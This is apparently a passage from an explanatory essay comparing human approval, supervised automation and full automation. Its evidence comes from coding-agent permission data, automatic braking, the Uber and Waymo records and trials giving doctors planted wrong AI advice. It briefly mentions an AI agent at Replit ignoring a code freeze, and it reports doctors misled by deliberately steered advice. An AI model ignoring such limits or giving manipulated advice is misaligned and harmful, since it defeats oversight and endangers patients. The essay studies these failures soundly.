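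Anthropic also looked at real sessions flagged by its safety system. Among those where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode and may choose different modes for different kinds of work. The harm ratings also came from an AI model.

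Manual approval is also less common than the default setting suggests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off. Without the automatic check, these users would have no check on what the agent does.

### When approval can help

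The trader at Citigroup could have spent an hour reading the warnings before any order reached the market, and cancelling at that point would have cost nothing, so speed cannot explain why the warnings failed. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders could click through them "with ease", though neither regulator established whether this trader did so out of habit. Speed was a problem at Knight once the market opened, because SMARS was trading faster than staff could diagnose the fault, even though they were working hard on it.

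Slower execution gives people more time to stop an error, and a backup lets them repair some of the damage, but neither makes them more likely to read a permission request.

Asking people for approval less often, so that they give each request more attention, might help only a little unless the requests also become easier to judge. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. A request to "delete the live customer database", for example, is easier to question than a line of code that has the same effect. Approving a whole plan may also suit people better than approving each command, but a safe plan can still lead to a dangerous command, just as Knight's correct customer orders led to millions of unwanted trades.

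A person's attention may be most useful on the few actions that a backup could not reverse. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment did not test that kind of review. A developer who sets aside ten minutes to check one deletion may do far better than someone approving the fiftieth request of the day.

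## Driving: warnings, automatic braking, supervised automation and driverless cars

A driver closing on a stopped car has a second or two to act on advice, much less than the ten minutes a developer can set aside to check one deletion. Driving is also a good task for comparing arrangements, because warnings, automatic braking, supervised automation and driverless cars are all in use on the same roads, and police and insurers record the crashes.

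A forward collision warning beeps or flashes and leaves the braking to the driver, so it is decision support. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a crash is imminent, while the driver does the rest of the driving. Partial automation steers and controls speed continuously while the driver watches, which makes it supervised automation. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel.

### Warnings and automatic brakes

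The most familiar figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared police-reported crashes in 22 states for cars with and without the optional systems. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and cars that also had automatic braking did so 50% less often. An early system that braked at up to 19 mph, without warning the driver first, cut these crashes by 43%, more than the warning alone did.

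Newer data suggest the warning is less effective. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, pools records of which cars have which features. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) estimated that a warning alone reduces rear-end crashes by 16%, and a warning with automatic braking reduces them by 49%.

The latest estimate for the combination is almost the same, at 49.1% (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 49.7%). It comes from PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), which covers 98 million vehicles. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the estimate is 55.3%. PARTS no longer estimates the effect of warnings alone, because too few new cars have a warning without automatic braking. Its data also record only whether a car left the factory with a system,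 and some drivers will have switched theirs off.

The driver's reaction time explains most of the difference. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph is 60 feet from a stationary one. Hard braking stops it in about 40 feet, so a system that brakes at once avoids the crash. A driver who takes a second and a half to respond to a beep would cover 66 feet in that time, and so hits the other car before braking. Unlike Allegheny's call workers, a driver who has looked away from the road also has no information to add to what the sensor detects.

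Automatic braking can also cause crashes. If the software mistakes a shadow or a bridge for an obstacle, the car may brake hard on an open road, leaving the driver behind little time to react. Those crashes are left out when researchers count only how often equipped cars hit the vehicle ahead. Cicchino also found that cars with both systems were struck from behind 20% more often than the same models without them. Some of that increase may come from correct braking, since a car that stops just in time can still be hit by the car behind it.

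False braking can also affect many cars at once. In October 2021 Tesla sent a software update to drivers testing its driver-assistance features, and a fault in the update caused false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla withdrew the update within about a day and recalled 11,704 cars, which it repaired with another update.

If automatic braking misses a real obstacle, though, the driver is usually no worse off than in an ordinary car, because they are already steering and looking ahead. Like a hard limit on a trading desk, it checks a person's work and otherwise does not intervene. This advantage could shrink if drivers began to rely on it.

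When a car drifts off the road, steering it back also prevents more crashes than warning the driver, but the difference is much smaller. PARTS found no significant reduction in single-vehicle road-departure crashes from a lane-departure warning alone (2%, with an interval from −0.5% to 4.7%). Cars that could also steer back into the lane had 5% fewer of these crashes, and 9% fewer with moderate or worse injuries. Pedestrian braking systems cut the crashes they target by only 8.5%. Even a system that brakes quickly has to detect the pedestrian first, and some pedestrians step out too late for any car to stop in time.

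### What drivers do when the car steers

Partial automation can keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the one ahead for an hour at a time. The driver has to watch the road throughout and be ready to take over without warning, which is much harder to sustain than it sounds.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads and half in simulators. Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on. The effect was 0.51 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73), moderate by the usual conventions. The largest increase was in glances at the instrument panel, some of which may have been attempts to check the system, but drivers also looked more at things unrelated to driving.

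The evidence that drivers take up other activities, such as texting, is weaker. The overall increase was small, at 0.28 standard deviations, and came mostly from three simulator samples. On real roads it was 0.11 and not statistically significant. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with no effect were less likely to be published, but found no such signs for glances. Mental workload barely changed, so supervising doesn't seem restful, even though it leaves drivers less attentive to the road.

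Drivers who look away more won't necessarily crash more, because the software also prevents some mistakes. IIHS (2024) reported two analyses of the same Nissan and BMW models, one of insurance claims and one of police-reported crashes. In the claims data, Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and partial automation brought no further improvement.

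The police data looked better for partial automation. Rogues with warning and braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, and those with partial automation had 62% fewer. But the advantage of partial automation was as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use it, as on the highways it was designed for. The advantage was also greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights, which probably explains part of the difference. Among the BMWs, partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes.

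David Harkey, the institute's president, called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a fair reading of these results, but they come from cars of model years 2013 to 2019, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the system was on when a car crashed, so they could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Separate ratings of such systems, in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, suggest one reason for the lack of benefit. Many of the systems did not adequately monitor whether the driver was watching the road, or gave reminders that were too late or too weak.

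The benefits of emergency features, by contrast, grow as more are added. CollisionWeek's *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance* (2026) reports up to 39% fewer claims for Mazdas with bundles of these features. The average claim cost more, partly because the systems prevented many of the cheap crashes and partly because sensors are expensive to replace.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

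The best-documented failure of supervised automation killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. A Volvo carrying Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

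| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg while the car is travelling at 44 mph, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification changes several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
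| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle fully in the lane, too close to steer around, and a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and the car sounds an alert and begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | Vasquez brakes |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

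Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false braking. When the software detected an emergency, Uber relied on the operator to respond during the delay. The alert gave her a fifth of a second, too little time for the warning to be useful, and Uber had not designed the car to warn her any earlier.

Herzberg was about 360 feet away when the radar detected her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or at least reduce the impact. Safety depended on the operator catching such errors, but she had to notice the danger without help, at a moment nobody could predict, after many uneventful trips along the same route.

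Volvo sold this model with collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber disabled both in the test car whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with those systems working. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation.

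The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who takes the blame when a system fails. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it, even though the operator may have had little control over the system. Her main examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

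Vasquez fits the description only partly. She did have control and could have braked at any time, and the NTSB named her distraction by her phone as part of the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and doing too little about complacency among operators. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown what they were doing. Vasquez did not make those decisions or the decision to build in a one-second delay.

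The crash also had consequences for Uber. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that it and a later crash involving Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. The law still put the criminal responsibility on one employee. If companies conclude from this that inattention is the operator's responsibility, they have less reason to design a job that people can do.

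### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Most evidence on the safety of driverless cars comes from one company, Waymo. In a peer-reviewed study, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work there, compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same places and on similar roads. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a later study of crash types, notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. That reduction was 96% for crashes with a reported injury (confidence interval 87% to 99%). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists reductions of 92% for pedestrian crashes and 85% for suspected serious injuries.

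Waymo's own data now cover more than 270 million miles, up to the end of June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. That is 55 fewer of these serious crashes, which implies about three where the benchmark predicts about 58.

Waymo chose the methods and had a commercial interest in the result, so Teoh and colleagues at IIHS made their own comparison, which they have submitted to a journal. Driverless companies have had to report even trivial contact to the US government, while human drivers often don't report quite serious crashes to anyone. The researchers read the description of each incident and judged that a reasonable person would have called the police about only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles.

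Carrier Management (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over the roughly 50 million miles studied, or 1.3 per million miles. That rate is 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. Other drivers rear-ended them 40% less often, so Waymo doesn't seem to have gained its advantage by braking in ways that surprise the drivers behind.

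The reduction varied widely by city. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is unreliable because Waymo was new there during the study period, but the smaller reduction in San Francisco is harder to dismiss.

Some objections to Waymo's study also apply to this one. Both rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. The judgments about which crashes people would report are also subjective. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids using mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. This comparison can't show whether driverless cars crash less, but its results are consistent with especially large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes.

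Insurance claims provide the closest thing to a direct comparison between full automation and a person whose car can warn and brake. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than the latest cars with modern driver assistance. Its advantage over all cars was nearly the same, so the reductions are not only the result of comparing new cars with old ones.

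These figures don't establish how often driverless cars kill people. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, and Quartz (2026) notes that analysts consider the data limited because the worst crashes are rare and the cars drive on pre-mapped urban roads. A good record on the streets of Phoenix is therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on a snowy highway. Harkey said the cars were safer "on a limited scale".

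### When every car makes the same mistake

Crash rates also leave out the failures that most clearly distinguish a driverless fleet from human drivers. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across much of the city. Many of Waymo's cars stopped at or near intersections and stayed there, adding to the traffic jams, and the company suspended its service.

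Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and it said they had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car asks a remote employee to confirm what it should do. There were enough remote staff for ordinary days, when cars get confused at different times, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind.

This failure was fairly gentle, because people noticed it immediately and a stationary car does little direct harm. But a blocked street can hold up an ambulance, and stopping is not always safe. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software then moved the car to get it out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet towards the kerb. Every Cruise car had the same rule, which was reasonable after most collisions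 but terrible after this one. The company recalled all 950 cars to change the software.

Waymo's cars also failed to stop for school buses. American drivers must stop for a bus that is letting children on or off, but in autumn 2025 the cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. None of these incidents led to a crash, so the crash rates don't include them. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, whose software it had already updated without garage visits or driver retraining.

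The Austin school district reported more violations after the update, which should have been the clearest case of one correction fixing every car. A software fix reaches the whole fleet, but if it is incomplete, every car keeps the fault. By contrast, an official in the district's police department pointed out that about 98% of human drivers who receive one ticket for passing a bus do not receive a second.

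The larger the fleet, the more harm a fault can do before anyone notices. Waymo's total mileage rose from about 220 million miles in March 2026 to about 270 million in June, which is more than half a million miles a day. One day with a bad update therefore exposes the public to as many miles as an average American drives in about 40 years. The Tesla case shows that a company can withdraw a faulty update within a day when drivers complain. A driverless car has no driver to report a fault, and a passenger may not notice that the car has passed a bus illegally.

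In 2026 the NTSB also opened an investigation into a Waymo car that hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. One crash is little evidence of how safe the cars are on average, but if the cause turns out to be a rule about speed near schools, every car in the fleet will have been following it.

### The person as backup and the machine as backup

Judged by average accuracy, driving is a difficult case for anyone who wants a person to make every decision. Warnings alone prevent about a sixth of rear-end crashes, warnings with automatic braking prevent about half, and the one driverless service with good data has far fewer crashes than human drivers do. A driver who needs a collision warning generally lacks both things that the usual argument for decision support assumes a person has, which are time and knowledge that the machine doesn't have.

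On the evidence so far, supervised automation is the worst of these arrangements, with no clear benefit beyond that of the emergency systems in the same cars. The machine drives while a person watches for its mistakes, and people are bad at monitoring for long periods. Automatic braking works well with the roles reversed, since a machine can monitor a human driver for years without losing concentration. Simulator studies have examined at length the separate problem of how quickly people recover when they have to take over.

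Even so, a partially automated car would not be safer without its supervisor. A Nissan with nobody watching would soon hit something, because its software cannot handle many ordinary traffic situations. Waymo's cars have more sensors and much more capable software, and they keep to streets the company has mapped. Much of the difference between supervised and driverless cars therefore comes from their sensors and software rather than from whether someone is supervising.

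A fairer test would compare the same machine with and without a supervisor. Waymo could come close to running this test, since some of its cars still drive with a person at the wheel. Carrier Management reports that 25 of the 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes happened during supervised driving. But Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless trips, so nobody outside the company can compare the crash rates to see whether the supervisor helped.

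## Doctors who receive wrong AI advice

Medical researchers can score a doctor's answer to a written case before and after the doctor sees the software's recommendation. They can also score the software's own answer, which is what the patient would get under full automation. The three scores let them compare decision support with full automation, which Waymo's published mileage doesn't allow. But most trials of advice from large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, collect only some of these scores, which makes several of the best-known results harder to interpret.

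### Errors planted in half the cases

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half of the doctors were offered the model's real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

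Three graders marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each doctor was in. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors with error-free advice named the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

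The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. The 84.9% includes any gain from correct recommendations. If the doctors would have scored 73% on their own, the flawed advice did no net harm, because its three correct recommendations made up for its three wrong ones. The trial also didn't compare the doctors with the software deciding alone.

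A rough estimate of that comparison is still possible. Suppose both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, getting 90.5% of the leading diagnoses right. To average 76.1% over all six, the doctors with flawed advice must have got about 62% right on the other three. Using the adjusted difference for leading diagnoses, 18.3 points, gives about 54% instead. If every planted error changed the leading diagnosis, a system that adopted the advice automatically would have got none of those three right. The doctors therefore seem to have got more than half of these cases right despite the flawed advice, though they did much worse than colleagues who had sound advice.

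Some doctors may have avoided being misled because they never read the wrong advice. NEJM Clinician notes that only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so those who did read the wrong advice probably got less than 62% right.

In response to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that any wrong information has this effect. They have a point, because the researchers did not compare ChatGPT's errors with the same errors in a textbook or from a colleague. Without that comparison, the trial can't show that doctors trust a machine more than they should trust anyone. The source of the wrong idea makes no difference to the patient, but a model can spread it to many more patients than a mistaken colleague can.

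### A traffic light beside the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 72 doctors with AI training. This time both groups were offered advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in the advice for three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

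The light helps doctors decide which recommendations to doubt, which a general warning to be sceptical does not. However, the trial tested the light and the benchmark figure together, so the figure may have contributed little. Every group's advice also contained errors, so it isn't clear how much of the damage from those errors the two cues prevented.

The errors in the study were also easier for the light to flag than those it would encounter in a hospital. Three AI models from different families produced the ratings, and the researchers had inserted the errors by hand, so the models had no reason to share them. When a model makes a mistake by itself, other models may make the same one, perhaps because they learned from the same outdated guideline. The light would then be green beside a wrong answer, and both the advice and the light would mislead the doctor.

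### How much wrong advice gets through

*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by Hudes, describes a 2026 study of more dangerous errors, released as a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. The researchers gave 225 doctors written cases in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as brain injuries. The doctors made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time when the researchers steered the AI's advice towards a harmful choice, compared with 2% when the advice was sound.

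Full automation would presumably have made the harmful choice every time, so the doctors roughly halved the harm. But only two of the 225 doctors noticed that someone had manipulated the advice. As in Allegheny County, people could limit the damage without finding its cause, so a hospital would still need to track how often doctors reject the advice.

Errors planted for a study may be easier or harder to spot than the ones software makes by itself. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers real consultations in African primary care. Its evaluators judged that 115 of the AI's responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, and that 37 of these raised major safety concerns.

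The clinicians did not act on the harmful advice in 48 of the 115 cases. They appeared to adopt part of it in 42 and all of it in 25. They therefore caught between 42% and 78% of the harmful advice, depending on how much harm the partly adopted advice could do. Some clinicians may have planned the same treatment before they saw the recommendation, in which case the AI failed to correct a human error rather than causing a new one.

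Almost all the responses (99%) aligned with local clinical guidelines, so most of the harmful ones must have aligned too. A response can contain several recommendations, and one dangerous item may appear in an otherwise sensible treatment plan. An automatic check that only tested whether responses followed the guidelines would have missed most of the harmful ones.

Doctors looked more reliable in a physical simulation of an intensive care unit. *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?* concludes that they would stop most unsafe recommendations. Even at a simulated bedside, a doctor can check a strange suggestion against the monitors. But doctors deferred to medical software before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of computer-read electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat,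 in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots.

### Sepsis treatment: when doctors improved poor advice

The closest comparison between doctors' decisions and automatic adoption of AI advice comes from the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors have to decide how much to give of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied a system that compares each patient with similar past patients. It estimates the risk of death for each plan on a grid of fluid and vasopressor amounts, and recommends the plan with the lowest risk.

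The researchers first applied the system to the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments the patients' doctors had chosen. This advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as those where the reasonable treatments varied widely or several organ systems had abnormal readings. An estimate from old records is weaker evidence than a trial, but this one suggests a system could outperform doctors on average and still do badly on the patients who are hardest to treat.

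Automating the mild cases and sending the severe ones to a doctor would not have solved this here, because the system did about as well on severely ill patients as on others. A hospital would have to sort cases by how complicated they were, which is harder to judge from a chart than severity.

The researchers then gave 228 American critical care doctors up to six complex cases. The doctors saw one of three kinds of advice, and each handled one case without any. A panel of five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

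| Advice | Optimal treatment chosen by doctors | Optimal treatment if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors given a single recommendation did far better than they would have by adopting it automatically, which is good evidence that they limited the damage from poor advice. They also seemed to do better than unaided doctors, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the evidence that the advice helped them is weaker.

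They did this partly by adjusting the advice. Doctors who received a recommendation chose that exact plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for doctors without AI. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. But when the advice was poor, they also tended to choose a plan one step away on the grid, such as one with a little more fluid or a lower dose of the drug. When the advice was good, they chose these neighbouring plans less often than unaided doctors did. Among decisions made with poor advice, neighbouring plans were optimal much more often than plans further away.

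Sorting the doctors' decisions into "accepted" and "rejected" would miss some of the advice's influence. A doctor who prescribes half the recommended dose has in one sense rejected the advice, but might never have considered that dose without it. Some participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. One felt that "someone else was watching over me".

When the advice was wrong, pilots in the icing experiment did better with the less prescriptive display, but the doctors here did better with a direct recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. Time probably explains part of the contrast, since the doctors took a median of 106 seconds per case and a pilot in a stall has a few seconds. The choices also differ, because a pilot can't turn the wrong response to a stall into the right one by adjusting it slightly.

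The less prescriptive formats, meant to protect the doctors' independence, also caused problems. Doctors given several options complained that opposing recommendations came with similar confidence. Doctors given a list of treatments to avoid sometimes followed it even when it ruled out good ones. When the list was poor, they chose the treatments on it only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for unaided doctors.

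### Doctors who score below the software

In the studies discussed so far, the software was wrong unusually often, either by design or because the cases were hard. The doctor's contribution looks different when the software is usually right.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first trials, run in late 2023 with 50 doctors and GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups spent about the same time on each case. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

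Access to the model therefore gave the doctors little of its advantage. One early explanation was that they lacked practice at writing prompts. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial of treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. The paper also cites a review by Wang and colleagues, which found that clinicians with language models do better on average than those without on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied widely, and Wang and colleagues warned of substantial publication bias, so the true average may be smaller.

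*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows how doctors can improve with AI help and still do worse than the AI alone. In this study of skin disease, 46 doctors working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites its sources, and could change their own. CORA's score without the doctors can be calculated from the study's counts.

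| Who answered | Wrong answers out of 736 | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 215 | 70.8% |
| Doctors after seeing CORA's answer | 128 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 92 | 87.5% |

CORA was wrong 92 times. The doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of those cases, a catch rate of 34%. But they finished with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, a false override rate of 10%, mostly because they stuck with their own mistake. Review by a doctor therefore increased the number of errors from 92 to 128. At these rates, review would reduce errors only if CORA were wrong more than about 24% of the time.

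If a fault made CORA wrong on half of the questions, and both rates stayed the same, the doctors would reduce errors from 500 per thousand answers to about 380. They might do much better or worse, because their catch rate depended heavily on the citations. Among doctors who first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from CORA, 23 of 25 kept their answer when they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA, compared with 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

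The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources themselves. A doctor already inclined to believe CORA may have read its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the change of mind. Still, if a fault attached convincing references to wrong answers, doctors could catch fewer errors just when catching them mattered most. Explanations are not a dependable remedy either. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

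In trials on written cases, the doctor and the software get the same paragraph, so the doctor can't press on the patient's abdomen, ask a question the case's author didn't think of, or notice that the patient looks worse than yesterday. These trials therefore probably underestimate how often a doctor would catch an error at the bedside. But they also give the software a tidy summary of the relevant facts, which somebody in a real clinic has to collect and type in.

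### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

Asking doctors to answer before they see the AI's advice seems an obvious precaution if a wrong suggestion narrows their thinking. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up for the purpose. One group read the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. In both groups, the AI then listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

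Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference within the margin of error. Doctors in the second group had scored 75% before they saw the AI. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score. Structuring the conversation around a comparison seems to have helped more than plain access to GPT-4 did in 2023, when doctors worked on the same cases.

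Doctors did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most, when the AI went first (p = 0.026). In the doctor-first group, seeing the AI's advice raised this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. So doctors who give an independent answer first can still change it for the worse. The dermatologists had also answered first, and they changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

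The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The researchers had instructed the system to analyse each case independently, but doctors who went first pasted their own answers into the conversation along with the case. The AI's independence depended on an instruction, as did the code freeze that Replit's agent ignored. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) describes how this influence can make the AI's advice better or worse.

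An AI's second opinion is a poor check on a doctor's analysis if the AI has already seen that analysis. If the doctor has missed a diagnosis, the AI may miss it too, and their agreement will make the doctor more confident. It would be safer for the doctor and the AI to each finish their analysis before seeing the other's. Comparing the two could then show real disagreements. This would take more time, though the two orders in this trial differed by only about a minute per case.

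Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the AI's advice, so their results show average performance. Doctors who saw the advice before answering did slightly better than those who answered first, but the advice was usually right. With a faulty system they could easily do worse, because doctors who have not yet formed a view have less to compare the advice with. A hospital might reasonably show doctors the AI's advice first for routine diagnosis, and have them answer first where a wrong treatment would be hard to reverse.

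### Doses and prescriptions without case-by-case approval

Some medical software already acts without a person approving each action. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make almost no insulin, that read a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjust the dose. A clinician chooses the patient's settings in advance, and the patient still has to enter meals on most of these pumps. In Liu and Liu's scheme, this is bounded action under delegated authority, because the clinician approves the limits and the pump gives each dose within them.

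Brown and colleagues (2019) directly compared automation with decision support in 168 people with diabetes. They assigned some to an automatic pump and the others to an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor, which patients read to make the adjustments themselves. Over six months, people with the automatic pump spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 59% for the others. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar. One person with an automatic pump developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tubing that delivers insulin failed.

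The automatic pump was more accurate on average, and its ordinary errors are also fairly gentle. Each adjustment is small, and a new reading arrives within minutes, so if one dose is slightly too high, the pump can give less next time. If it loses the sensor's signal, it can return to a pre-set rate. Liu and Liu recommend more generally that systems withhold, downgrade or suspend their actions when the conditions for safe use no longer hold. The tubing failure shows the limits of this approach, because the pump can raise the dose without the insulin reaching the patient. Someone still has to notice the rising glucose and change the tubing.

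Renewing a prescription provides no such feedback. In January 2026, Politico reported that Utah was letting the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for common drugs, excluding pain medication and ADHD drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the software can issue them by itself. It is meant to send uncertain cases to a doctor.

That review is a sensible start, but 250 cases are too few to rule out rare errors. Even if the doctors found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2% (with 95% confidence), or 120 wrong renewals in every 10,000. The review would also miss a fault introduced by a later software update. Sending uncertain cases to a doctor doesn't solve this, because a patient may not mention a new drug that interacts with the old one, and nothing in the case would then mark it as uncertain. Continuing to check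 a random sample would catch more of these problems at a modest cost.

Doctronic had also told the state that its treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The cases were not renewals, and agreement with doctors is a weaker test than whether patients did well, but the rate of disagreement was low. Many patients run out of a drug because they can't get an appointment, so a fair assessment of the pilot would count the harm from missed renewals as well as from wrong ones.

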